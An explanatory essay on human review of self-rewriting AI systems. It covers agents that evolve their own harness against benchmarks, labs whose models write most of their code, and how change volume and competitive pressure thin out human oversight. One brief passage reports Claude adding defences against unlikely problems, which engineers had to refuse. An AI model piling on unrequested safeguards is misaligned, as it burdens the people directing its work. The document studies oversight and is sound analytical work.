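# Speed pressure and human review of AI systems that rewrite themselves

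## Systems that rewrite themselves, and what reviewing them involves

A self-rewriting system is an AI system whose output changes the instructions, memory, code or weights that determine how it behaves later, whether or not a person approves the change. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and nobody can understand them by reading them line by line, as a programmer can with code. A harness is the set of instructions, tools and control code that turns a text-producing model into an agent that can open files, run programs and carry out tasks with many steps.

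Software companies have long asked a second person to read a change before it reaches the product. How far that practice carries over to self-rewriting systems depends on which of three arrangements is being reviewed, and discussions often conflate them. In the first, an agent edits its own instruction files and memory while somebody is using it. In the second, an agent rewrites its harness over many rounds, and test scores help determine which versions produce the next ones. In the third, a laboratory has its model write the code for the laboratory's products and training pipeline (the software that turns data into a new model), while people set the goals and approve the results.

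### Agents that edit their own instructions and memory

Many agents begin each session by loading a text file that describes their role, manner and limits. An agent with permission to write to that file can add a line that will load in the next session. Memory works in a similar way. The agent decides what to store, and the harness later fetches stored items that look relevant. Neither kind of change needs retraining or a new release, and a person approves it only if the operator has built an approval step.

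In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) describes one live agent of this type, Aineko, which can edit its own character files, has tiered memory and internet access, and runs continuously. Tallam says many deployed agents already have the same features. That is probably right, and it would make this the most common of the three arrangements today, but the claim is based on a handful of systems, not a survey of deployments. Some research agents go further. Live-SWE-Agent, listed in the field survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rewrites its own tools while working on a software problem.

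### Agents that rewrite their harness against a test

The idea of a system that rewrites itself goes back to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that makes a change to itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible for practical systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test.

The run starts from a single coding agent, built from a commercial language model with fixed weights and tools for running commands and editing files. In each cycle, a control program picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The system analyses the parent's logs from its last benchmark run and chooses one feature to add. The parent then writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent. The new agent attempts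 10 coding tasks, and if it shows that it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports, a version that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two attempts another 140. Any version that compiles and can still edit code enters the archive, and the control program discards the rest.

So the archive also keeps versions that score worse than their parents. A low score makes a version less likely to become a parent but doesn't rule it out, and the best SWE-bench agent descended from two such versions, created in rounds 4 and 56. After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%. A human engineer might have made the same improvements. For example, the agent learned to view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose between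 them. The final score is somewhat inflated because it is the best of 80 noisy results. Still, when Zhang and colleagues tested a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 19% of tasks with the original harness and 59.5% with the final one, a difference that is hard to attribute to luck.

One part of that design stayed out of the agent's reach, namely the hand-written procedure that turned benchmark logs into an instruction for the next change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, opened it to editing. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that writes modifications, and the meta agent may modify itself. The choice of parent remains fixed in the main experiments. For an agent with score α and n working children, the selection weight is

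w = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − m))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where m is the average of the three best scores in the archive. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent level with m and without children has a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.1 once it has four. A childless agent scoring 0.2 below m has a weight of about 0.12, so a weak version that the search has neglected can overtake a strong one that it has already used often.

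The hyperagents' score at predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper rose from 0 to 0.71 on held-out papers, although the initial zero was due more to wrongly formatted answers than to inability. The meta agent's changes to itself matter more for review. In these runs, it wrote itself a tracker for scores across generations and a memory of what had worked, including a note that one round of edits had over-corrected. Zhang and colleagues then moved evolved meta agents to a new task, grading mathematics solutions, and held them fixed. They produced a gain of 0.62 when paired with an untrained task agent, and 0.63 when the evolved task agent was transferred too. Nearly all the transferable benefit therefore came from the meta agent, so a reviewer who read only the task agent's code would miss its source.

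In both experiments, each new version of the system must pass an automatic check, but no person approves it. The researchers confined the agents to sandboxes (isolated computing environments), oversaw the runs and kept the tests outside the agents' control. The 2025 team also monitored the code changes, reported no sign of harmful behaviour, and did not deploy the resulting agents. It warned that a change selected for its benchmark score could introduce a vulnerability that the benchmark does not measure. This arrangement is still used mostly in research.

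### Laboratories whose models write their code

The third arrangement is already routine at two of the largest AI developers. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging, or adding to its shared code, as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. These figures count lines merged to production. Anthropic's leadership has also given a looser estimate of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the share at about 75% of new code in *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026). Singh's *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says* quotes his description of that code as "AI-generated and approved by engineers". The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code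 is now written by AI* gives earlier figures of 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025.

Both companies' figures are self-reported, and they are not strictly comparable because lines merged to production and "new code" may cover different things. Neither figure means that a model is building its successor alone. A share of lines measures only who wrote the code. It counts a line that repairs an export button the same as a line that changes a training run, and it leaves out decisions about what to build, which experiments deserve computing time and whether a new model is fit to release. On whether AI can build its successor fully autonomously, Anthropic wrote, "We are not there yet", and said the remaining gap was in judgement about goals.

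The company tested that judgement itself, with mixed results. It asked models to suggest a better next step for 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. A Claude judge preferred the suggestion from the company's best model, Mythos Preview, in 64% of cases. But for 127 moments when the researcher had already chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

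Fortune (2026) reported in January that Claude Code writes about 90% of its own code. The model's output thus becomes part of the harness in which the model later runs, which meets the definition of a self-rewriting system. Unlike in the Darwin Gödel Machine, people choose the goals, and the changes go through a company's review process before they reach the product.

### Five layers that can change

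How much a reviewer can do depends on which part of the system changes. Tallam divides a persistent agent into five layers and scores each one from 0 to 1 on observability (how well people can inspect it) and reversibility. The scores are Tallam's illustrative estimates, not measurements.

| Layer | What it contains | How readable | How reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The base weights, with the model's broad knowledge and abilities | Only through behaviour (0.25) | Hardly at all (0.02) |
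| Post-training | Further training that shapes refusals and default conduct | Only through behaviour (0.40) | With difficulty (0.20) |
| Self-description | Role prompts and character files | Fully; a reader can compare versions line by line (1.00) | Easily (0.95) |
| Memory | Stored experiences and the rules for retrieving them | Contents readable, influence unclear (0.55) | In part (0.35) |
| Weight updates | Fine-tuning that the agent's own behaviour feeds | Barely (0.15) | With difficulty (0.10) |

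Tallam combines these scores into a "governance load", which multiplies a layer's rate of change by its effect on later behaviour and by one minus its reversibility, then divides the result by its observability (plus a small constant). Self-description scores 0.02 although it changes most often, while memory scores 0.61 and weight updates 0.90. The exact values are not very meaningful, but the ordering is plausible, and it implies that the layer that is easiest to review is not the one that most needs it. The layers also interact. In a small experiment by Tallam, restoring an agent's original self-description left much of its altered behaviour in place.

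Changes to weights are hard to reverse in the sense that a company cannot easily remove one learned effect and keep the others. If it has saved a copy of the old weights, it can still undo all the changes at once by restoring that copy.

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its harness's tools and control code, which the scheme does not treat as a separate layer. This code is as readable as a character file, though there is usually far more of it. An agent that edits its own notes changes the self-description and memory layers. Model-written code at a laboratory can affect any of the five layers, because some of it runs the training that produces the weights.

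### The life of an ordinary change

Suppose a company with conventional practices were considering one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements, the tool that shows selected lines of a file. The author, a person or an agent, would edit a separate copy of the code and open a pull request, which submits the change for checks and approval. The pull request would show line by line what changed in the code and explain why.

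Automated tests then build the software and run it. For an agent's tool, they might check that the viewer returns the right lines and handles an empty file, and a benchmark run might check that the agent still completes its usual tasks. If a test fails, the author revises the change and the tests run again. Next, one or more reviewers read the difference, ask questions, and approve the change or send it back. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer also reads each change before it can merge.

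After the merge, the new viewer is part of the shared code, but customers may not have it yet. A release usually bundles many merged changes, and companies often give it to a small share of users first and watch for errors before giving it to more. If something goes wrong, engineers can roll back to the previous release. They can also revert the single change, which restores the code it replaced. The revert is a new change and needs its own checks.

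The review log is the record of all this, and it is often spread over several tools. A well-kept log contains roughly the following.

| Step | What the review log records |
|---|---|
| Proposal | The author, the date, the exact difference in the code and the stated reason |
| Tests | Which checks ran, on which revision, and their results, including failed attempts |
| Approval | The reviewers, their comments, the edits they asked for and the time of approval |
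| Merge | Who or what merged the change, when, and an identifier for the resulting revision |
| Release | The version number, the changes in it and which users received it when |
| Rollback | The symptom, the person who decided, the version restored and the change undone |

The research systems keep different records. In the hyperagent experiments, Zhang and colleagues logged all prompts, tool calls, outputs, code differences, failures and evaluation results, which is more than many companies keep about how a change was written. But the logs contain no approvals, because nobody approves the individual revisions. An agent that edits its own memory may leave even less of a record, perhaps only the new contents of a file. Rolling back such an agent's code does not by itself remove what it stored while the faulty version was running.

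### The two jobs of review

Review is meant to catch bugs, security holes, and changes that don't match their descriptions. It is also meant to keep people's understanding of the system current, so that someone can predict how it will behave, repair it when it breaks, and judge the next proposal. Both purposes are implicit in Anthropic's standard for good code, which must work and be written so that another engineer can understand it and build on it.

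When people wrote the code and their colleagues read it line by line, the reviewers could find bugs and learn how the system worked at the same time. Now an automated reviewer may find a bug that every human missed, and the author, perhaps another agent, may fix it without any person learning how that part of the system works. The product is then better, but the people responsible for it know less about it. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore", though a single remark doesn't show how common the feeling is.

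Faults that reviewers miss usually show up eventually as failed tests, complaints or rollbacks. Reviewers' loss of understanding is harder to detect, because an approval looks the same in the log whether the reviewer worked through the change or glanced at it.

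## How the number of changes outgrows human review

How carefully a reviewer reads a change depends partly on how many others are waiting. Backlogs used to be a smaller worry because writing code took longer than reviewing it, as the open-source developer Armin Ronacher observed in *The Final Bottleneck* (2026). Changes did wait for review, but mostly because nobody had got round to them. People who both wrote and reviewed code were unlikely to produce much more than they could read, but with coding agents they easily can.

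### Review as a queue

Suppose that an average of λ changes arrive for review each day, and that the available reviewers can get through an average of μ, their review capacity. The simplest model in queueing theory treats the reviewers as one desk. Changes arrive at random moments, independently of one another, and the time each one takes varies at random around an average (it follows an exponential distribution). If λ is smaller than μ, the average number of changes at the desk, including the one under review, settles at

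L = λ / (μ − λ).

Little's law, which holds for almost any stable queue, states that L equals the arrival rate times the average time W that a change spends in the system, or L = λW. Dividing by λ gives

W = 1 / (μ − λ).

If a team can review 100 changes a day and 90 arrive, the average change spends 0.1 day waiting or under review, and about nine changes are in the system at any moment. If 99 arrive, the average change spends a full day there, and about 99 are in the system. A 10% rise in arrivals therefore makes the delay ten times longer, even though the team can still keep up on average. The delay grows because arrivals bunch together. Reviewers can't save spare time from a quiet morning for a busy afternoon, and a team working close to its capacity has little spare time to clear a backlog.

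At 120 arrivals a day, the formula no longer applies. The backlog grows by 20 changes a day and reaches 600 after 30 days, which is six days' work. Real teams differ from the model because they have several reviewers, take urgent changes first and hurry when the queue is long. In February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had more than 2,500 open pull requests. Ronacher pointed out that many pull requests in such queues eventually become impossible to merge because the surrounding code has changed, and their authors may have lost interest by then.

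A team that receives more changes than it can review can accept fewer changes, find more reviewers, spend less time on each change, or let some changes through without a person reading them. Neglecting the backlog is a disorderly way to accept fewer changes. Tools that explain a change to its reviewer are a way to spend less time on each one. A change that only an automated reviewer reads counts as unread, because no person learns from it.

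Automated tests can also fall behind the number of changes. Danjou, in *Steve Yegge Deleted the Wrong Thing*, describes how Yegge, a programmer, runs about forty agents on an online game. They produce about 175 commits (saved changes) a day, and sometimes 250. Building the game takes half an hour, so he could test only 48 commits a day if he built and tested them one at a time. Batches of ten should have raised that to 480, but when a batch fails, someone has to split and rebuild it to find the faulty commit, and his queue still reached 166. He then stopped testing commits before merging them. He now merges 120 to 150 at once and sends agents to repair whatever breaks.

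Danjou accepts the arithmetic but objects that this loses the link between a failure and the agent that caused it. By the time a test fails, that agent has finished, and nobody can ask what it was trying to do. Danjou admits that he sells software for queueing merges, but his objection is sound. Losing the link affects review as well as repair, because a review log is much less useful if it can't connect a fault to the change that introduced it and the reason for that change.

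### From 2,500 changes a day to 30,000

Some self-rewriting systems produce few enough revisions for a person to read. The Darwin Gödel Machine went through 80 rounds in about two weeks, or roughly six a day, and a person spending ten minutes on each could have read each day's revisions in an hour. Laboratories whose models write most of their code have far more changes to review.

In May 2026, Anthropic merged about 2,500 changes a day into its main repository, which holds the code most of the company shares. By September, it was merging more than 30,000 a day, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026). They call manual, line-by-line review at such speeds "incredibly difficult if not impossible". The 30,000 excludes changes to Claude Code, which has its own repository. Both figures are the company's own counts.

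Suppose one person spends ten minutes reviewing each change. Then 30,000 changes a day take 5,000 hours to review, which requires 625 people reading for eight hours each. May's 2,500 changes a day would have taken about 417 hours, or 52 people. Few people can read code attentively for eight hours, and at four hours a day the number of reviewers needed doubles to 1,250 and 104. Even if 625 people could read for eight hours, they would only just keep up, with no slack for a busy day.

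Anthropic's engineers probably didn't give every change that much attention even before the volume rose twelvefold. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that only 16% of the company's pull requests received substantive review comments before it introduced an automated reviewer, and 54% did afterwards. The 16% only suggests that human review was fairly light, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to add.

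The rise in changes also overloaded the system that stores the code. In its post *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, Anthropic said its biggest development bottleneck was source control, the software that keeps every version of the code and records who changed what. The company had been using Git, the industry standard, which by default gives every user a complete copy of the history. That history had grown to almost 100 gigabytes, and automated tests were fetching code about 25 million times a day. According to the newsletter Second Thoughts, which quotes the post at length, Anthropic at one point ran several hundred internal copies of the repository to cope.

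Its replacement, Scion, keeps the history on central servers and sends each machine only the files it needs. Seven people built Scion, along with a new code review tool called Antique and about half a dozen related systems, and moved the company over to them in five months.

The Japanese technology site @IT, citing Anthropic's post, reported that a lock that makes each change wait its turn is no longer workable when thousands are merging in parallel. Anthropic therefore concentrates on automated tests that run after the merge and before the software goes into use, and Claude repairs the resulting conflicts. This is more orderly than Yegge's method, but a merged change may still have passed fewer checks than it would have before.

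The Scion team still reviews every change to its own system, but its engineers now check what a change is meant to do instead of reading each line. This is the third way out, spending less time per change. Such a review can stop a change that should not be made at all. The engineers said they often had to tell Claude "no" when it broke a basic constraint of the design or built defences against unlikely problems. This kind of review is less suited to catching code that does not match its description. For that, the team has to rely on its tests, which it says are among the most thorough it has worked with.

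Anthropic expects its own growth to continue and other companies to meet similar limits within 6 to 12 months. The second prediction is doubtful, at least at this scale. Mynavi News's *AIによるコード生成急増でGitが限界に？* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it uses far more tokens (the units of text in which AI use is measured and sold) than other firms could realistically pay for. GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) describes more ordinary growth. Over a year, uploads of code to the company's hosting service rose by 50% and runs of automated checks by 40%. These figures are far smaller than Anthropic's, even though GitLab sells tools for handling this growth and so has reason to stress it. A 50% rise can still exceed what reviewers can handle. If a team can review 100 changes a day and receives 70, the rise would bring that to 105.

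### A company that doubled its output

The best outside evidence comes from a less extreme case. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis or writing.

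To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after that person first used an AI coding tool. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. This method, a staggered difference-in-differences design, removes influences that affected all developers equally, such as the target. It can't rule out that some developers changed their working habits in the same month they started using AI.

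Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Output went up by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as that developer used it more. In their main estimate, He and colleagues found that adoption and accumulated use together multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. The size of the effect is uncertain. Two stricter methods gave an average effect of adoption of about 14% and 18%, and neither result was significant at the 5% level. The total matters more than the cause for review, because reviewers had to deal with the extra pull requests whatever had produced them.

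| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests across the company | Baseline | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers acting as reviewers | Baseline | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | Baseline | About twice as many |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
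| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share eventually merged | 91% | 85% |

The company used three of the four ways out. It found more reviewers, but not enough. Those reviewers probably spent less time on each change. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, so this is only indirect evidence of haste. The company also let more changes through without human review. Their share rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of pull requests tripled, so the number of unreviewed pull requests grew roughly ninefold if both figures start from about the same period.

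Delays rose, as the queue model would suggest, then fell because the company let more changes bypass careful human review. He and colleagues tracked the time from a developer's first commit to the merge. The threshold for the slowest tenth of pull requests climbed through 2025 to about 66 hours, then came down in early 2026. For pull requests on which a human reviewer had commented, the threshold peaked at about 114 hours and then stayed around 73, compared with about 63 before the rise.

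So far there is no sign that thinner review led to a sudden drop in quality. AI-written pull requests merged at about the same rate as others after allowing for size, author and month, and the revert rate fell slightly across the company. People who submitted AI-written changes were busier afterwards, but in the following two weeks they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. If thinner review had let many obvious faults through, at least one of these measures should have worsened.

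But these measures are weak tests of damage that appears slowly. He and colleagues caution that the measures miss incidents, undiscovered defects and code that becomes harder to maintain, and that the company's "created by AI" label may favour safer changes. A change is also reverted only if somebody notices the fault. The researchers chose a company with unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories, and regard their estimates as an upper bound on what an average firm would see. That warning applies most clearly to the gain in output. A firm with less money for AI would probably have fewer extra changes to review, but perhaps also less automated review to handle them.

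Human review became scarcer at this company because the total number of changes grew, not because reviewers neglected AI-written ones. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that those with the AI label were about as likely as others to receive a human review. After the target was set, the AI-labeled pull requests also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge.

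Open-source data fit this explanation fairly well. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects on GitHub from 224 organisations. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, a rate that held steady from early 2024. The rate for pull requests with such traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower. But weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. The review rate for one such group, which the study calls "fleet operators", fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

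*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports less review in open-source projects. In its sample, most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. About two thirds came from contributors with no ownership of the code, meaning they had little record of work on it. Projects approved low-ownership contributions faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members, though it would be more sensible to give them more of the reviewers' scarce attention. The two studies may differ on how often people review AI-assisted work because they chose different projects, since the first looked only at AI developers and larger organisations with AI projects. Both rely on formal reviews, so they miss anyone who read a change without leaving a record.

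### Whether most of the changes are trivial

A count of changes, like a share of lines, doesn't show what each change does. If most of Anthropic's 30,000 daily changes are as minor as a corrected comment, 625 is a large overestimate of the readers needed. According to @IT, the company's review tool can already distinguish changes that only touch comments from those that alter sensitive logic.

This objection has some force, but the share of trivial changes would have to be very high. If 90% of the changes could safely go unread, reading the other 3,000 at ten minutes each would still take 500 hours a day. That would require about 63 people, more than the 52 needed to read every change in May. The human workload could have stayed level only if the share of changes that need a reader had fallen to a twelfth of what it was four months earlier. Agents may well split their work into smaller pieces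 than people do, which would explain part of such a fall, but it is hard to believe that this explains all of it.

At the company He and colleagues studied, changes became larger. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. With AI use, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold and new features 2.1-fold, while routine maintenance grew at about the same rate as pull requests overall. This breakdown is rough because the researchers classified pull requests by title, and AI tools write more regular titles than people do. AI-written code can be wordy, so more lines don't necessarily mean more work accomplished, but reviewers still have to read them.

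Given the sizes of the changes, ten minutes also does not seem a generous allowance. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on a 61-line change covers about 370 lines an hour. But the average change is far larger than the median because a few changes are huge. In April 2026, developers at this company changed about 12,500 lines across 43 pull requests, or roughly 290 lines each. At the same pace, a change of that size would take about 47 minutes. Some of those lines come from automatic generators and need no close reading, so the true average is presumably between 10 and 47 minutes. The raw count of changes therefore probably understates how much the reading load grew at this company.

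A small change can also have a large effect. During a two-week effort to make Claude's website and desktop app faster, Anthropic's engineers found that a single dash in a reply could freeze the page for about a second, and a twenty-line change fixed it. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* describes the project. It is the best counterexample to the claim that people can't keep up, because Claude wrote more than 3,000 changes and people approved every one. The team says that none of them caused an incident for customers or had to be rolled back.

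At ten minutes each, reading the changes would take 500 hours, or about six people working full time for two weeks. A company of Anthropic's size could do that. Engineers put risky changes behind switches that could turn them off, and released the riskiest to employees first. The work was also unusually easy to check, because the team could count processor instructions before and after a change, and an automated test rejected anything that pushed the count back up. Most changes to an agent's instructions or to a model's training code have no single number that shows whether they are good.

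### Slowing the inflow

The remaining option is to accept fewer changes, which the company in He and colleagues' study did not do. Ronacher argues for this option because, if work arrives faster than a team can finish it, a longer queue only postpones the failure. The team then needs to slow the sources of work (backpressure) or turn work away (load shedding). Ronacher cites Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from contributors who aren't yet trusted and sometimes takes a "vacation" from open-source work.

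Ronacher also argues that because a machine can't be held accountable for what it ships, a person must be, and that person needs to understand the machine's output. He thinks machines should review code too, before any person sees it. But if the number of changes keeps growing, he expects people to end up rubber-stamping each morning what machines wrote and reviewed overnight.

Ronacher's argument is weakest where it moves from responsibility to understanding. Companies often answer for products that nobody has inspected individually. Ronacher mentions the textile mill, which took responsibility for bad cloth away from the individual weaver and replaced the cloth. But a faulty software change is harder to replace than cloth, because later changes build on it. If the software is part of the system that writes those changes, the fault may affect them too. The case for understanding is therefore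 stronger for software than for most mass-produced goods, although it doesn't show that someone must read every change.

Throttling is easier for an open-source project than for a company, which may lose sales while its changes wait. It has become easier in one respect, because discarding an agent's work wastes less human effort than discarding a colleague's. In April 2026, developers at the company He and colleagues studied spent an average of $856 each on Claude Code, or about $20 per pull request, not counting other tools or people's time. A limit on the number of pull requests could backfire, because developers would have a reason to bundle several changes into one, and reviewers would have just as much to read. A limit on lines, or on the estimated hours of unread work, would be harder to evade.

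Ronacher is not confident that throttling can last. He says he doesn't know what should replace it if the pace keeps rising, and allows that future generations may laugh at the whole worry. A company unwilling to slow down can still choose which changes go unread, for instance by approving them according to risk tier. He and colleagues recommend making that choice in advance, setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and tracking the code that people no longer examine. The company they studied officially measured success by merged pull requests per engineer, and a manager who looked only at that number would have seen it double but missed the change in review.

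## The commercial cost of waiting for review

A company that delays a change for review may lose sales, let a rival offer the same feature first, and hold up any work that depends on the change. If it ends the review early, it risks paying for damage from faults that a longer review would have found. The length of a review depends on how these costs compare and how much of the damage the company itself would have to pay for.

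### When a firm stops reviewing

Suppose a change has a chance p₀ of containing a serious fault, and that t days of review reduce the chance of an undiscovered one to p₀·e^(−rt). The rate r describes how quickly reviewers find faults. Each day of review costs the firm c, and a fault that gets through costs it L. The firm's expected cost is

C(t) = ct + p₀·L·e^(−rt).

It is lowest when another day of review would cost exactly as much as it saves, which happens at

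t = (1/r) · ln(r·p₀·L / c).

At that point, the remaining chance of a fault is c/(rL). If c is larger than r·p₀·L, the firm does best not to review the change at all.

The following numbers are invented. Let p₀ be 20% and r be 0.5, which means that each day of review removes about 39% of the remaining risk. A day of review costs $1 million and a fault costs $50 million. The first day reduces the expected loss by $3.9 million, the third by $1.4 million and the fourth by $0.9 million, which is less than the day costs. The best time to stop is after 3.2 days.

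| Invented case | Cost of a day (c) | Firm's loss from a fault (L) | Best review time | Remaining chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $1m | $50m | 3.2 days | 4% |
| Delay costs more | $4m | $50m | 0.4 days | 16% |
| Firm bears a larger loss | $1m | $200m | 6.0 days | 1% |
| Reviewers work twice as fast (r = 1) | $1m | $50m | 2.3 days | 2% |

When a day of waiting costs $4 million, the firm shortens the review to less than half a day and the remaining risk quadruples, even though the change is no more dangerous than before and the reviewers are just as good. This can happen without anyone at the firm being careless, because the shorter review is cheaper for the firm.

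In the $200 million case, suppose the firm pays only $50 million of the total harm from a fault, and customers and bystanders bear the rest. The firm then stops its review after 3.2 days, but it would continue for 6.0 days if it had to pay for all the harm. Stopping early saves the firm about $1.3 million in expected costs and adds $4.5 million to everyone else's expected losses. Legal duties can narrow this gap by making the firm pay for more of the harm.

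Faster reviewers both shorten the review and lower the risk, so a short review isn't necessarily a poor one. If the initial danger of a change, p₀, were 40% instead of 20%, the firm would review for 4.6 days instead of 3.2, but the remaining risk would still be 4%.

This assumes that the firm knows p₀ and L, but in practice it has to guess. A firm that puts the chance of a fault at 5% when it is 20% will stop reviewing after less than half a day, as it would if delay were four times as expensive. Treating r as constant also overstates how well review works, since reviewers tend to find the easy faults first and some faults appear only in use.

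### What a delayed revision holds up

When a company delays an ordinary feature, it mostly loses the income from that feature. A revision of a self-rewriting system may also help to build later revisions, so delaying it can delay them too. Suppose three later revisions can't start until this one is approved, and a day's delay to each also costs $1 million. Each day of review then costs $4 million, which cuts the best review time from 3.2 days to less than half a day. Waits also add up, so if each of ten successive revisions waits 3.2 days, the tenth arrives 32 days late.

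Later revisions can also inherit a fault, so L should rise with c. If both quadruple, the best review time stays at 3.2 days. But a firm notices a delay immediately and pays for all of it, while an inherited fault may appear months later, be hard to trace and harm somebody else. The firm's estimate of L will therefore probably rise less than c.

A company can avoid much of the cost by using a new revision internally while the review for its public release continues. The review still protects customers, but by the time it ends, the revision has already helped to build its successors. If the company also holds the revision back internally, it can keep working with the previous one, so it loses only the extra research speed the new one would have provided.

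### METR's measurement of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on this comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is based on eleven weeks of work at the company by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. The staff held about 15 interviews and examined data on computing power, headcount, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models.

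METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

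METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. It guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in research. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old pace without that help.

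People still direct this research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up their work mainly by assisting them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. These figures come from informal polls and interviews, and a twelvefold gain is hard to reconcile with a pace that has only doubled. People may be overestimating the benefit, or much of the extra work may add little to the next model. Still, if a new model is even moderately more useful than one a few months older, going without it for several weeks is a real sacrifice.

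Review also takes up a larger share of the development schedule when new models arrive faster. A six-week review would take up less than a quarter of a six-month interval between models, but nearly half of a three-month one. The three recent internal models that METR examined finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. As 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out, each faster generation leaves less time to check a model before it helps build the next.

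Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR's report ran to about 100 pages, but the agreement let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't public, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The estimate of AI's share is especially hard to check because most of the reasoning behind it is missing. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this and said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. His concern is reasonable, but it means that competition limits outside scrutiny of Anthropic's research as well as the time for internal review.

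McCandlish also promised a report within weeks on the pace of progress at Anthropic and on where the company stood against its own safety policy. The policy has a threshold at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic gave a partial answer five days later in a document for its share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day before that document, Anthropic had written that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about the company's direction. Zinner found no separate announcement that the threshold had been met, and Anthropic said further reports would follow.

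Anthropic may have crossed the threshold months earlier. In August, it had estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already passed the threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the August report, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. Anthropic told investors in October that it might not recognise an acceleration until afterwards, and a week later added that this had already happened. A firm that recognises acceleration late is likely to underestimate how much a new model will affect later ones, and may base its review times on that underestimate.

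### How rivals change the calculation

In the review-time model, c is a fixed amount, but when companies compete, it also depends on how close the nearest rival is. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, examines a simple version of this problem in which teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

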